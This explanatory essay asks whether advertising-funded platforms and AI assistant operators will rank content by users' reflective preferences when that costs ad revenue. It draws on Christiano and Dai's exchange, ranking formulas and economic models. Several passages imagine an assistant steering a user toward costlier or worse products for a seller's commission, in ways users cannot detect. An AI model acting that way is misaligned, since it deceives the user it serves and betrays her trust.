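# Whether platform companies will build AI that serves users' preferences when this costs them advertising revenue

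## What serving users' preferences means, and how advertising pays for platforms

Platform companies run services that connect users with content, sellers or advertisers. These services include social networks, search engines, marketplaces and, most recently, AI assistants (conversational products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI that answer questions and may carry out tasks). On all of them, software picks the few items a person sees out of thousands or millions. Better AI could base those choices on a much closer understanding of what each person would want. But Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertisers, who pay for attention and sales, and users may not want to give as much attention or buy as much as advertisers would like.

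The question is whether a company that could build the AI its users prefer would release it, knowing it would bring in less advertising revenue. Some writers expect companies to do so once the service is valuable enough. Others think their dependence on advertisers will hold them back. Some think nobody yet knows how to find out what users want, which would make incentives a secondary matter. Others think the change will have to come from regulators or rival software.

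### Engagement and preference

Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, time spent and return visits. It appeals to companies largely because they can easily count it for every user. Preference is harder to define. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what the person says they want when asked. Reflective preferences are what the person would want with more information and more time to deliberate, as Vendrov and Nixon put it in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*.

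"What a user wants" can fairly be read in three ways, and each calls for a different feed. For example, a nurse opens a video app after a late shift and watches forty minutes of strangers quarrelling, so her revealed preference is for more quarrels. When a survey in the app asks what she would like to see, she picks world news, because she thinks an informed adult should watch it. If she looked over a record of her evenings on a free morning and noticed that she sleeps badly after both the quarrels and the news, she would ask the app to show her ten minutes of clips from her sister and a few old friends and then stop.

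Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe the gap as a general problem with applying machine learning to human behaviour, because a recommender system predicts clicks, which can be mindless, while its designers hope to identify preferences. *Compass* (2026), a research design for a video feed, prompts users to write down their reflective preferences as they scroll, because behavioural signals can gradually steer recommendations away from those preferences. A written preference is still only an estimate of the reflective one, which nobody observes directly. The dispute over platform companies is still mostly about reflective preferences, since a company that serves only revealed ones will seldom have to give up much advertising revenue.

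### How a feed ranks posts

The first recommender systems relied on what people said they liked. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the Usenet discussion forum, asked readers to rate items with a single keystroke and predicted which items each reader would rate highly. Designers found it hard to get people to rate every post or film and turned to signals that need no extra effort from the user, such as clicks and purchases (Stray 2021, *Beyond Engagement*). Most systems now combine many such signals into one score.

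Ranking is the step in which a system scores the candidate items and decides what a user sees first. Facebook (2021) explained its own version through an invented user, Juan. Since his last visit one friend has posted a photograph of a cocker spaniel, another has posted a video of her morning run, and a Page he likes has published an article about the Milky Way. To put such posts in order, a typical system predicts the chance that the user will take each of several actions on each post. It multiplies every chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

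score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Instagram's main feed works this way. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes a "value model", a weighted sum of engagement predictions, which the late stage of ranking applies to a few hundred candidates each time a user requests the feed. Companies keep many details of their formulas secret, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* compares these algorithms to cars and smartphones, which outsiders can understand well enough without knowing the proprietary parts.

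X, formerly Twitter, has gone further and published code and weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Such a change can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a provocative post has a 2% chance of drawing a reply from a certain user and a 10% chance of a like, while a holiday photograph has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Leaving all other actions aside, the provocative post scores 0.32 under the 2023 weights and the photograph about 0.27. With the reply at 5.0 and the like still at 0.5, the provocative post falls to 0.15 and the photograph ranks first at about 0.23. The order changes because the company gives replies less weight, even though the user's predicted behaviour is the same.

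The weights also rest on assumptions about what an action means. Some people like nearly everything they see, and in a simple sum this habit gives likes extra influence on every post's score, regardless of the post itself. Meta corrects for this on Instagram with baselines for the viewer, the item and the request. This makes engagement a better guide to revealed preference, but the company still can't learn from it whether the nurse is glad she watched.

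X adds advertisements after it ranks posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which traces a post through code that X released in 2025, describes filters that remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and then a step that mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and recommendation modules. Advertisers therefore have an interest in a post's score even if they don't affect it, because posts keep users scrolling and scrolling creates places to show advertisements.

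### How advertising income arises

"The paying customers for these businesses are not the users, but advertisers," Wolfram (2019), in *Optimizing for Engagement*, told a subcommittee of the United States Senate. Stephen Wolfram, who heads a software company, concluded that maximising advertising income must be a key objective of such businesses, alongside good service to users. He had never worked in the content selection business himself, so this is an inference from who pays rather than an insider's account. The arithmetic behind it is simple:

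advertising income = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

A company can raise its income by attracting more people, keeping them longer, showing them more ads per hour or charging more for each ad. The number of ads per hour is called the ad load; on a search engine or an assistant, it is the number per page or per answer. Longer use and a heavier ad load affect the user's interests most clearly. A higher price per ad may only reflect a better match between the ad and the person, which need not harm the user.

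Meta's accounts illustrate the formula. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported that it delivered 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher. Together, these increases imply growth of about 25% in advertising revenue, close to the 26% growth in total revenue, which reached $64.60 billion. The number of people using at least one of its apps each day grew by only 3%, to 3.64 billion, so the average person saw roughly 7% more advertisements than a year earlier, because of longer use, a heavier ad load or both. Total revenue was about $17.75 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

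Advertising is not the only reason feeds rank by engagement. Stray points out that nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, whatever its business model, and that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. A subscription service also wants people to come back, but a platform funded by advertising earns money directly from each additional minute of use, including minutes the user later regrets.

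### Two posts

Suppose a platform can show a user one more post in her feed and has two to choose from. She would spend 60 seconds on post A and later rate it 2 out of 5. She would spend 40 seconds on post B and later rate it 4. These ratings are an imperfect measure of what she prefers on reflection. The platform shows 60 ads per hour of viewing, or one per minute, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads, or one cent each.

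| What the company ranks by | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | A |
| Advertising income | 1.00 cent | 0.67 cents | A |
| The user's later rating | 2 | 4 | B |
| Seconds, plus 5 for each rating point | 70 | 60 | A |
| Seconds, plus 15 for each rating point | 90 | 100 | B |

A company that shows B gives up a third of a cent. If it makes the same choice once a day for each of a billion users, it gives up about $3.3 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year.

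The two mixed scores in the table are closer to what companies can do in practice, since they can add a predicted rating to the formula. B scores higher than A once a rating point counts for more than 10 seconds of viewing. At the stated ad load and price, 10 seconds are worth about a sixth of a cent, so the weight on ratings determines how much ad revenue the company will give up for a higher rating. A company can truthfully say that it takes satisfaction into account and still set the weight so low that A always scores higher.

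The loss of a third of a cent assumes that the user spends 20 seconds less on the app. If she spends half an hour there whatever it shows her, she will see 30 posts like A or 45 like B, and 30 advertisements either way. If the feed places an advertisement after every fifth post instead of every minute, half an hour of B carries nine advertisements and half an hour of A carries six, so the better-liked posts earn more. Income falls when the total time falls, but it could rise later if satisfied people return more often, which would increase the number of users and hours in the formula. Experiments are needed to measure these effects.

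### Christiano's proposal of 2016

On 1 December 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published *Optimizing the news feed*, a proposal for feeds, on his blog. Christiano (2016) separated the choice of what to optimise from the problem of how to achieve it. Choosing the goal is a judgement about what a feed is for, and it can consider the good of society as well as the individual user's wishes. He suggested using machine learning for the technical task of finding posts that meet the goal.

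In discussion of the post, Christiano described the kind of service he had in mind as one that surveys users in detail about what content to display and explicitly optimises for their preferences. As a procedure, it runs as follows:

1. The company fixes the goal before it looks at any clicks. For a feed that serves its users, the goal is to show what they would want on reflection.
2. It asks a sample of users, about particular posts, whether they would want the feed to show them such things.
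3. It trains a model on the answers, so that the model can predict what a given user would say about a post that nobody has asked her about.
4. It ranks the posts by the predicted answer.

Stray describes companies training a model on survey responses in this way, as they already do with clicks, and adding its predictions to the ranking score alongside likes and comments. Christiano's version differs in that viewing time would not by itself raise a post's score. The model could still use viewing time as evidence, since people often watch what they value. In the example of the two posts, B would rank first regardless of ad load or price.

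The separation is useful because it distinguishes two problems with feeds that need different remedies. A company may have chosen the wrong goal because of its incentives, a problem that can persist however good its models become. Or it may have chosen the right goal but be predicting it badly, in which case more survey answers and better models would help. The procedure doesn't establish how well a survey answer captures a reflective preference, and the nurse who ticked "world news" is a reason for doubt. It also gives companies no reason to adopt it, though Christiano expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in this direction over the following decade.

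### Feeds, search engines and assistants

Vendrov and Nixon treat the Facebook news feed and the YouTube homepage as central examples of recommender systems. They treat search engines, shopping sites and personal assistants as less central, because users must express an intent through a query or a set of constraints. This difference affects where an advertiser's interests can influence what the system recommends.

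When a user opens a feed, she gives almost no instruction and the company decides what to show her. The advertiser's interest can therefore affect the number of advertisements and, less visibly, the ranking weights, which can favour whatever keeps her in the app. A search engine user has said what she is looking for, and a long visit may only mean that she has not found it. Income from search depends more on the number of searches and the price of the advertisements beside the results than on time spent. The points of conflict in search are how many paid results appear above the unpaid ones, how clearly the company labels them, and whether it has reason to leave the unpaid results a little worse than it could make them.

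Users give the fullest instructions to an assistant that acts for them, and leave it the most discretion in carrying them out. Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in August 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts, according to the Associated Press's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The company that deploys such an assistant and writes its standing instructions, called the operator, can place a labelled advertisement next to an answer, as OpenAI does for some users of ChatGPT. It can also have the assistant make a sponsored recommendation, which is one the assistant makes or favours because a seller pays the operator. When the assistant completes purchases, a seller's payment can influence which shop it buys from, and the user may never see the alternatives.

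Each decision also involves more money. Suppose the nurse asks an assistant to buy her a pair of work shoes. The pair that suits her best costs $90 and earns the operator nothing, while another costs $110 and earns it a 10% commission. If the assistant buys the more expensive pair, the operator earns $11, as much as 1,100 of the one-cent advertisements in the feed would bring in.

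## The case that companies will build it once it is valuable enough

Christiano thought it would probably be a bad sign if Facebook and similar products did not move towards his proposal within a decade. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, asked what would make them do it. Dai could think of a company putting citizenship above profit, government regulation, or a market solution such as a paid version or a rival network, but said any of these would surprise him. Christiano answered that serving users would cost the companies so little that they might do it for reasons other than profit. He later made the stronger claim that they would end up serving users in the long run whatever their motives.

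### Public image, conscience and a small cost

Christiano argued that companies like Facebook and Google care about their public image, and that this might be reason enough for them to optimise for what users prefer. He was thinking of recruitment even more than customers. If Google ran its services this way and people understood the benefits, while Facebook openly kept optimising for things its users did not want, Facebook could find it harder to hire. He also argued that owners and engineers do not care only about profit, and sometimes do things to make the world better when the cost is modest. He admitted that he knew more people at Google than at Facebook. He did not expect either company to charge for a version that served its users, because he did not think the change would cost much advertising revenue.

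Dai also asked why it was not already a bad sign that Facebook had done nothing like this. Christiano replied that the method had been much less feasible five years earlier, before technology companies changed how they worked with machine learning, and that the public had since become more interested in responsible optimisation. Facebook already surveyed some users about how much they liked what they saw, and made individual corrections to its ranking, such as demoting posts that beg for likes. Christiano's proposal would turn such corrections into an explicit goal for a model to learn.

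These motives are enough only for changes that cost the company relatively little. In the earlier example, showing the better-liked post once a day to a billion users cost $1.2 billion a year. If managers think a better reputation is worth $300 million a year, they will make only improvements that cost less than that. Dai doubted that concern for its reputation would lead Facebook to do even this much, since the company must have seen the complaints coming for years. He also thought this concern could work against the proposal, because a feed built around each person's preferences would expose Facebook to the charge that it traps people in filter bubbles, where they see only views they already hold.

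Christiano gave a probability of more than 50% that within five years, by the end of 2021, Google or Facebook would run a service that used detailed surveys and had users' preferences as an explicit goal. The forecast does not exclude services that also optimise for engagement, such as those that add survey predictions to their ranking scores. Dai cited an article in the online magazine Slate about a panel of users who rated Facebook's feed. Facebook had come to treat the panel as one source among several, and its staff checked each change against other measures, including time on the site and advertising revenue. Dai expected the company to keep making these checks and to serve users' preferences only as long as this did not reduce profits much.

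### The bargain

Dai then complained about Facebook features that seemed hostile to users, such as fake message notifications meant to make him install its messaging app. Christiano agreed that the company's behaviour had probably got worse as it turned to making money. He still thought that "at equilibrium services like Facebook maximize total welfare" and then take their share in a socially efficient way, for example as a payment. He thought the only open question was how long this would take.

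He did not spell out his reasoning, but a bargain between one user and the company is a plausible version of it. Suppose a feed ranked by the nurse's reflective preferences would be worth $60 a year more to her than the present one, and the company would lose $40 a year in advertising by giving it to her. At a fee of $50 a year, she and the company each gain $10. Any fee between $40 and $60 leaves both better off, so a company that doesn't make the offer forgoes profit. If the new feed were worth only $30 more to her, no fee would benefit both. On this view, companies will build the service once its value to users exceeds the advertising revenue lost by offering it.

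The bargain has four requirements:

- Users can tell the difference. If the nurse sees only an even chance that the new feed is any better, it is worth about $30 to her, and the company will keep the old one.
- The company can charge. It has to collect a fee from people who are used to paying nothing, some of whom do not have $50 to spare.
- Competition holds the fee down, or else the company can set a different fee for each user.
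- The deal harms nobody outside it. The nurse might happily choose a feed that spreads rumours about her neighbours. Advertisers count as well: if they lose $25 of profit when she switches, the deal destroys $5 of value overall, even though she and the company both gain.

### Dai's objection

Dai asked why the equilibrium should be efficient. He wrote that many economic models have inefficient equilibria, and that the conditions under which markets maximise welfare tend to be specific and hard to obtain in practice. One of his examples was the standard monopoly model, in which a single seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose five users value the better feed at $100, $80, $60, $50 and $45 a year, and the company loses $40 of advertising revenue on each one who switches.

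| Annual fee | Users who switch | Company's gain after lost advertising |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $60 |
| $80 | 2 | $80 |
| $60 | 3 | $60 |
| $50 | 4 | $40 |
| $45 | 5 | $25 |

The company earns most by charging $80. At that price, two users switch and three keep the old feed, including one who, like the nurse, values the new feed at $60 and could have struck a deal at $50. The two who switch create $100 of value, but all five would create $135. The company can earn more by making the free version worse. If that version becomes worth $10 a year less to every user, and people use it as much as before, each user will pay $10 more for the new feed. The company can then charge $90 and gain $100 instead of $80.

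Christiano did not answer this in the thread. Dai also raised it in a separate comment, asking whether Christiano had changed his mind and calling the disagreement important to resolve.

Christiano could have replied that a monopolist still builds the service. Dai's objection is mainly about welfare, and in the example the company offers the better feed and achieves nearly three quarters of the possible gain. But this reply holds only if the service costs less to develop than the monopolist would gain from it. If the surveys and models for these five users cost $90, the monopolist would gain only $80 and so would not build the service, although it would create $135 of value.

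He could also have said that monopolies do not last, which fits his remark that only the timing was uncertain. If a rival offered the same feed, the two companies would undercut each other until the fee came close to $40, because below that either would rather show advertisements. All five users would then pay the fee. But people stay on a social network because their friends are there, and a rival with a better ranking method cannot offer them those friends' posts. His prediction is also hard to test because it has no date. A company that still ranks by engagement in 2026 may not have reached the equilibrium yet.

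A third possibility is that the company charges each user a different fee. If it knew how much the feed was worth to each user, it could charge each of them a dollar less than that amount. All five would switch and the outcome would be efficient, but the company would keep $130 of the $135. Christiano's claim would be true, but users would be hardly better off.

Dai asked whether Christiano expected markets in general to be efficient or saw something special about Facebook. Facebook does have special features, but they mostly support Dai's position. Its users pay nothing, find it hard to leave and cannot easily see what another ranking would have shown them. The monopoly model gives little reason to think that companies will never build the service, but it undermines the idea that everyone who values the service above its cost will get it just by waiting.

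### What the companies say

Facebook had made a simpler argument a few months before Christiano's post. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Adam Mosseri, who ran the product, asked readers to imagine looking through thousands of stories a day and choosing the ten most important to them. He said those ten should be their feed. He called this good for business as well as right, because people shown things that interest them are likely to spend more time on the feed and enjoy it more, while people shown the wrong things leave dissatisfied. This is clearly at least partly true, since a feed of nothing but advertisements would soon have no readers. But the argument assumes that time spent and enjoyment always go together, and companies face a hard choice only when they don't, as with post A, which held the user for 60 seconds but earned a rating of 2.

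The economist Alex Tabarrok has similarly argued that Facebook spends billions of dollars attuning its algorithm to people's wants and needs. The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, objected that Facebook attunes the algorithm to its own wants and needs, which differ from its users' because it does not profit by selling them services. A user's return also does not show that the feed satisfied her. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that experiments typically find ranking by engagement raises long-term daily use by 1% to 9% over a chronological feed. Telling whether satisfaction brings people back more often therefore requires a long-run comparison with a feed ranked by preferences.

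Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, has long rejected the idea that advertising puts a company at odds with its users. Fortune (2014) described his irritation at Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, who had written that the user of a free online service is the product, not the customer. Zuckerberg's view has some support, because a company that charges its users also has interests opposed to theirs, such as over the size of the fee.

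Zuckerberg's main defence of advertising is that it keeps the service open to people who cannot pay. In an interview with Vox, *Mark Zuckerberg on Facebook's future, fake news, and Russian mischief*, he called it the only rational model for a service meant to reach everyone. He added that he bases decisions on what will matter to Facebook's community and thinks much less about advertising, probably to the dissatisfaction of his sales team. In *Understanding Facebook's Business Model*, Zuckerberg (2019) started from the principle that everyone should have a voice. The Jakarta Post's *We don't sell people's data, says Facebook's Zuckerberg* (2019) quotes his argument that a service for everyone has to be affordable to everyone, and that the best way to do that is to offer it free, supported by advertising.

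OpenAI now defends advertisements in ChatGPT on the same ground. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as a way to let more people use the free version and Go, an $8-a-month subscription, with fewer limits. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that these tiers need costly infrastructure, and that free users can avoid advertisements without paying if they accept fewer messages a day.

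The free-access argument exposes a weakness in the idea of an efficient fee. The bargain measures value by what people will pay, so a cleaner who could spend $5 a year on an assistant counts for less than an executive who would spend $200, even if the cleaner needs it more. Advertising can give her access by making the assistant free. This is a reason to carry advertisements, but not to choose posts or answers that suit advertisers. A company whose advertising income exceeds its costs can give up some of that income, rank by what users prefer and still charge nothing.

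OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust and user experience above revenue. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that the company's stated priorities put user trust ahead of user value, advertiser value and revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a commercial reason for keeping advertising out of the answers in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that people trust ChatGPT because it is at least trying to give them the best answer, and that taking payment to put a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for that relationship.

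Trust restrains a company more strongly when the company is more likely to be caught favouring advertisers. Suppose a user brings in $200 a year and would leave if she found that the assistant had steered her to a worse hotel for a $20 payment. The company loses by taking the payment if she has more than a one in ten chance of finding out. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. Her chance of finding out may therefore be far below one in ten, although researchers could raise it by comparing thousands of answers. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its advertising test had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. But such measures record what users believe, so they would look the same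 if advertisers had an influence that nobody noticed.

### Whether more capable AI strengthens the case

As assistants improve, users may be willing to pay more for a loyal one. If the assistant handles the nurse's shopping, travel and paperwork so well that a version loyal to her is worth $600 a year more than one that isn't, that far exceeds the $40 of advertising the company would lose. Even if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company's promise of loyalty is true, the offer is worth $300 to her. A monopolist might still price out some users, but it would have a strong reason to build the product. More capable models may also need fewer survey answers to predict what a person would say, which would make Christiano's method cheaper.

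The income a company gives up can grow as well, as with the commission on the nurse's work shoes. Sellers can also outbid her when their payment creates no value. Suppose two pairs of shoes both sell for $110 and cost the same to make, but one suits her slightly less and is worth $5 less to her. Its maker offers the operator an $11 commission. She would pay at most $5 to stop the operator from accepting, so no fee she is willing to pay can protect her. The commission only moves money from one company to another, and she ends up with the worse shoes, so total welfare falls by $5 even though the operator has acted rationally.

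Altman's solution for hotels is to show the best one and take the same cut from whichever the user books, so that no hotel can buy a higher place. This removes the maker's advantage in the shoe example. But if the cut is a percentage, the operator still earns more from a more expensive room. Tyler Cowen, the economist interviewing him, expected competition to limit the cut, because a user could find her hotel with the best assistant and then book it through a cheaper assistant. A smaller cut would reduce what an operator can earn by steering her, making it easier for her to outbid the sellers. Cowen pointed out that it would also leave less commission to pay for developing the best model.

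Altman replied that hotel bookings were certainly not the way to make money from the world's smartest model, and that he was happy for OpenAI to do some things that do not maximise its income. Nine years earlier, Christiano had counted on owners being willing to do this, and on it costing them only a modest amount. When Altman spoke in October 2025, he expected OpenAI to try advertising at some point but did not consider it the company's biggest revenue opportunity. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

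## The case that advertising-funded companies will hold it back

OpenAI's move into advertising fits an older, less hopeful view that a company dependent on advertisers will use better technology to serve users only where doing so costs it little. Google's founders held a version of this view as graduate students. In an appendix to their paper on the Google prototype, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

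### What Google's founders expected

One of their examples was a search for "cellular phone". The prototype's first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, because the page scored highly on PageRank, their measure of a page's importance based on links from other pages. They thought a search engine that took money for phone advertisements would find this result hard to justify to its advertisers.

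Brin and Page also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name, which it might not have needed if the engine had listed the page. They did not show that the engine left the page out on purpose, but the incentive to do so is real. They concluded more generally that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. They allowed that some advertising would survive any improvement, since some sellers will always want customers to switch products or have something new to offer.

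Brin and Page also thought users would punish only the bias they could see. OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top places in its search results, which caused an uproar, and it did not last as a search engine. An engine that slightly raised the scores of friendly companies and slightly lowered their competitors' would be much harder to catch, and they expected the market to tolerate it. Machine learning has probably made detection harder still. Wolfram told the Senate that even someone with a content selection system's complete program could not, in general, verify that it would never behave in some particular bad way.

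Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic. Google, the company they built around their own search engine, earns most of its money from advertisers. This does not prove their prediction right about Google, but it suggests that understanding the incentive to favor advertisers is not enough to keep a company from taking it on.

### Dai's argument from past conduct

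Dai applied similar reasoning to Facebook in 2016. He expected the company to put its profits first, so he thought it unlikely to hand the feed over to a system that served only users' preferences. He thought it would either keep manual control, so that it could override those preferences when it needed to, or give the system a goal that included other things. Facebook's checks on each change to the feed already included an automatic alarm that alerted key staff when a measure such as advertising revenue moved abnormally. Staff would therefore have known quickly how much revenue a better feed was costing. The alarm doesn't show that Facebook overrode its users, since any company would monitor its revenue.

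Dai's main evidence was Facebook's record. He thought that what the company had done about its users' complaints was the best predictor of what it would be willing to do later. This is a sensible way to judge a company whose public statements all favour the user, but the record reflects what Facebook could do as well as what it wanted to do, and by Christiano's account his method had only recently become practical. That excuses only what Facebook failed to build. Dai also complained about features it could have left out without any advance in machine learning, such as suggested posts that looked so much like friends' posts that he found them hard to tell apart and hard to block.

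Other companies have a similar record. *advertising is an emergent property*, an essay on platform businesses, describes several platforms that at first kept advertising out because they worried about user experience, quality or their brand, but adopted it once they had matured. By then they were so crowded that users struggled to find things, and sellers would pay well for a prominent place. Founders' early intentions therefore seem a poor guide to whether a platform will carry advertisements. They may be a better guide to the separate decision of whether to let advertisers influence the ranking.

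### Sending users the long way round

In *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2011) studied why a company that helps shoppers find stores might divert search, meaning make people search more than they would like. One reason is to earn more revenue from each visit, even if it gets fewer visits.

For example, suppose a shopping site has 100 visitors a day. If it takes them straight to what they want, each visit earns it $1, for a total of $100. If it leads them past another store first, ten people get annoyed and stop coming, but each remaining visit earns $1.30, for a total of $117. The site earns more by diverting them, even though it loses a tenth of its visitors.

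A fee reduces the gain from diverting visitors, because the site loses the fee from everyone who leaves. If each visitor also paid $2, the site would earn $300 by taking them straight there and $297 by diverting them. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) later reached a similar result in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, finding that platforms which charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them. With a fee of $1, however, the site would still earn more by diverting people ($207 against $200), so a fee does not always remove the incentive.

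### A model of addictive platforms

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms, such as feeds or games, that can make their service worse in a way that keeps people on it longer. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be. A user sees these choices, then decides which platforms to join and how much time to spend on each. A more addictive service gives her less benefit at any given amount of use, but it makes each further minute more valuable to her, so she finds it harder to stop. The service is free, and the platform's income rises with the time she spends on it.

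For their charts, they use a simple formula for what the user gets from a single platform:

net benefit = 1 − e^(d − a) − 0.5a

Here *a* is the time she spends, taken to be in hours a day, *d* is the platform's addictiveness, and 0.5*a* is what her time would have been worth elsewhere. When addictiveness is zero, she stops after 42 minutes with a net benefit of 0.15. If the platform raises addictiveness to 0.31, she stays for 60 minutes and her net benefit falls to zero. The company's income rises by 44%, and she is no better off than if she hadn't joined. A single platform facing a user with plenty of time will raise addictiveness to exactly this level.

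The user may have only so much time to give, and there may be a second platform of the same kind. The same formula then gives these results:

| Time she can spare | Platforms | Addictiveness | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 30 minutes | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 60 minutes | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If she has an hour to spare, competition helps her because she can threaten to spend the time on the other platform, but if she has only half an hour, it makes her worse off. A single platform already has all 30 minutes and gains nothing by making its service more addictive. (Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then leaves the service alone, though they don't need this assumption if addictive features cost something to build.) Two platforms can each take minutes from the other, so both make their services worse by making them more addictive,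 and they still split the half hour evenly. When addictive features are expensive enough, the platforms would earn more if they all agreed to limit them. A company that limited them alone would lose time to its rivals, so managers who would like a better feed might still not build one.

Rivalry need not work this way. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers an app whose rival switches to highly addictive content, which lengthens sessions but makes users less likely to return. The app may respond by showing fewer advertisements, and may end up being used more than before.

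### Advertisers need users to stay

One reply is that a company cannot sell the attention of people who have left. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), the podcast host Robert Wiblin made this point to Harris, who leads the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against addictive design. Wiblin knew plenty of people who had largely stopped using Facebook because they did not think it improved their lives. A company that expects this has a reason to build something people are glad to have used. Harris answered that Facebook had already accepted the argument and had adopted his movement's phrase, "time well spent".

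The reply is correct, but it only limits how bad a service can get and gives little reason to expect the best one. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the company makes the service just good enough to keep the user, who gets almost nothing from an hour a day. How users fare in practice depends on how good their alternatives are and how well they judge the service. The user in the model foresees perfectly what joining will do to her and stays away if it would leave her worse off. Real users who don't foresee this could end up worse off than if they had never joined. But Ichihashi and Kim say that their model does not suit people who can join a platform and then use it cautiously, and such people would do better than it predicts.

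### Advertisements that some people misread

A good advertisement can also help the person who sees it. Without one, the nurse in the earlier example might never hear of the shoes that suit her best. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, include this benefit in their model and still find that advertising can leave everyone worse off.

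Their model has a platform, a company with one product to sell, and two kinds of user. An advertisement takes time away from entertainment, but it gives each user a good or bad impression of the product, which is informative though sometimes wrong. Sophisticated users know how often a good impression is wrong, while naive users underestimate this, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the advertisement has been tailored to appeal to them.

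Suppose a pair of shoes suits 50 of every 100 people. The advertisement gives a good impression to 35 of those 50, and to 15 of the 50 whom the shoes do not suit. Sophisticated users who get a good impression put the chance that the shoes will suit them at 70%, since the shoes suit 35 of the 50 people who get that impression. Those who get a bad impression put the chance at 30%. Sophisticated users' average estimate is therefore 50%, the same as before they saw the advertisement. Now suppose naive users believe that a good impression is never wrong. Those who get one are certain that the shoes will suit them, while those who get a bad one put the chance at about 23%. Naive users' average estimate rises from 50% to about 62%.

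The amount each person buys depends on this belief:

purchases = β × (believed chance that the product suits) − price

β is a constant that measures how strongly people's beliefs affect what they buy. Because the relationship is a straight line, only the average belief matters for total sales. Advertising to sophisticated users helps them choose but leaves sales unchanged, so the seller will pay nothing for it. All the advertising revenue comes from naive users, who buy more than they would if they understood the advertisements.

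The platform therefore keeps adding advertisements until naive users are only just willing to stay:

what she thinks the advertisements tell her + entertainment she still gets = value of spending her time elsewhere

Sophisticated users value the same advertisements less, so they leave. Their leaving doesn't reduce what the platform earns from the seller, but the platform gives up the subscription fee it could have charged them. It therefore chooses advertising only if the true rate of misleading impressions is far enough above the rate that naive users assume. Otherwise it charges everyone a subscription. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the platform chooses advertising, both groups end up worse off than if it had never existed. Naive users buy shoes that don't suit them, and their extra demand lets the seller raise its price, which sophisticated users also pay.

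Offering a paid version alongside the free one makes advertising profitable in more cases, because the platform can keep its sophisticated users as subscribers while it fills the free version with advertisements. If the platform can also choose how persuasive the advertisements are, it picks the kind that naive users misjudge most. Acemoglu and colleagues note that generative AI can now tailor advertisements to each person in real time. People do learn from disappointing purchases, which in the model makes the heavy-advertising plan less likely and reduces the harm, but does not remove it.

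The model supports the claim that relevant advertisements help users. A planner who cared only about users would show some to both groups, but fewer to the naive. Naive users, however, would choose to see more advertisements than are good for them. If a company cited that choice as evidence of what they want, it would be relying on a mistake it profits from.

The strongest result, that sophisticated users bring in no advertising revenue, depends on the straight-line formula. With another formula, the platform might earn something from them too, though naive users would still be the better source of revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues also say their framework suits search less well, because people searching care mainly about their query. It therefore does not directly support what Brin and Page expected of search engines.

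*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) links higher advertising revenue per user to lower-quality content. When each user brings in more of this revenue, the platform wants to serve even people who value its content little. It must then let keener users keep more of the value they receive, or they would take the terms meant for everyone else. This costs the platform more when its content is better, so it spends less on quality. The result partly supports Zuckerberg's defence of advertising, since more people get the service, but the content they get is worse.

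### Whether feeds make people predictable

In all these models the user's tastes stay the same. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, goes further in *Human Compatible*, arguing that a system built to maximise clicks will do better by changing what people like so that they become easier to predict. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

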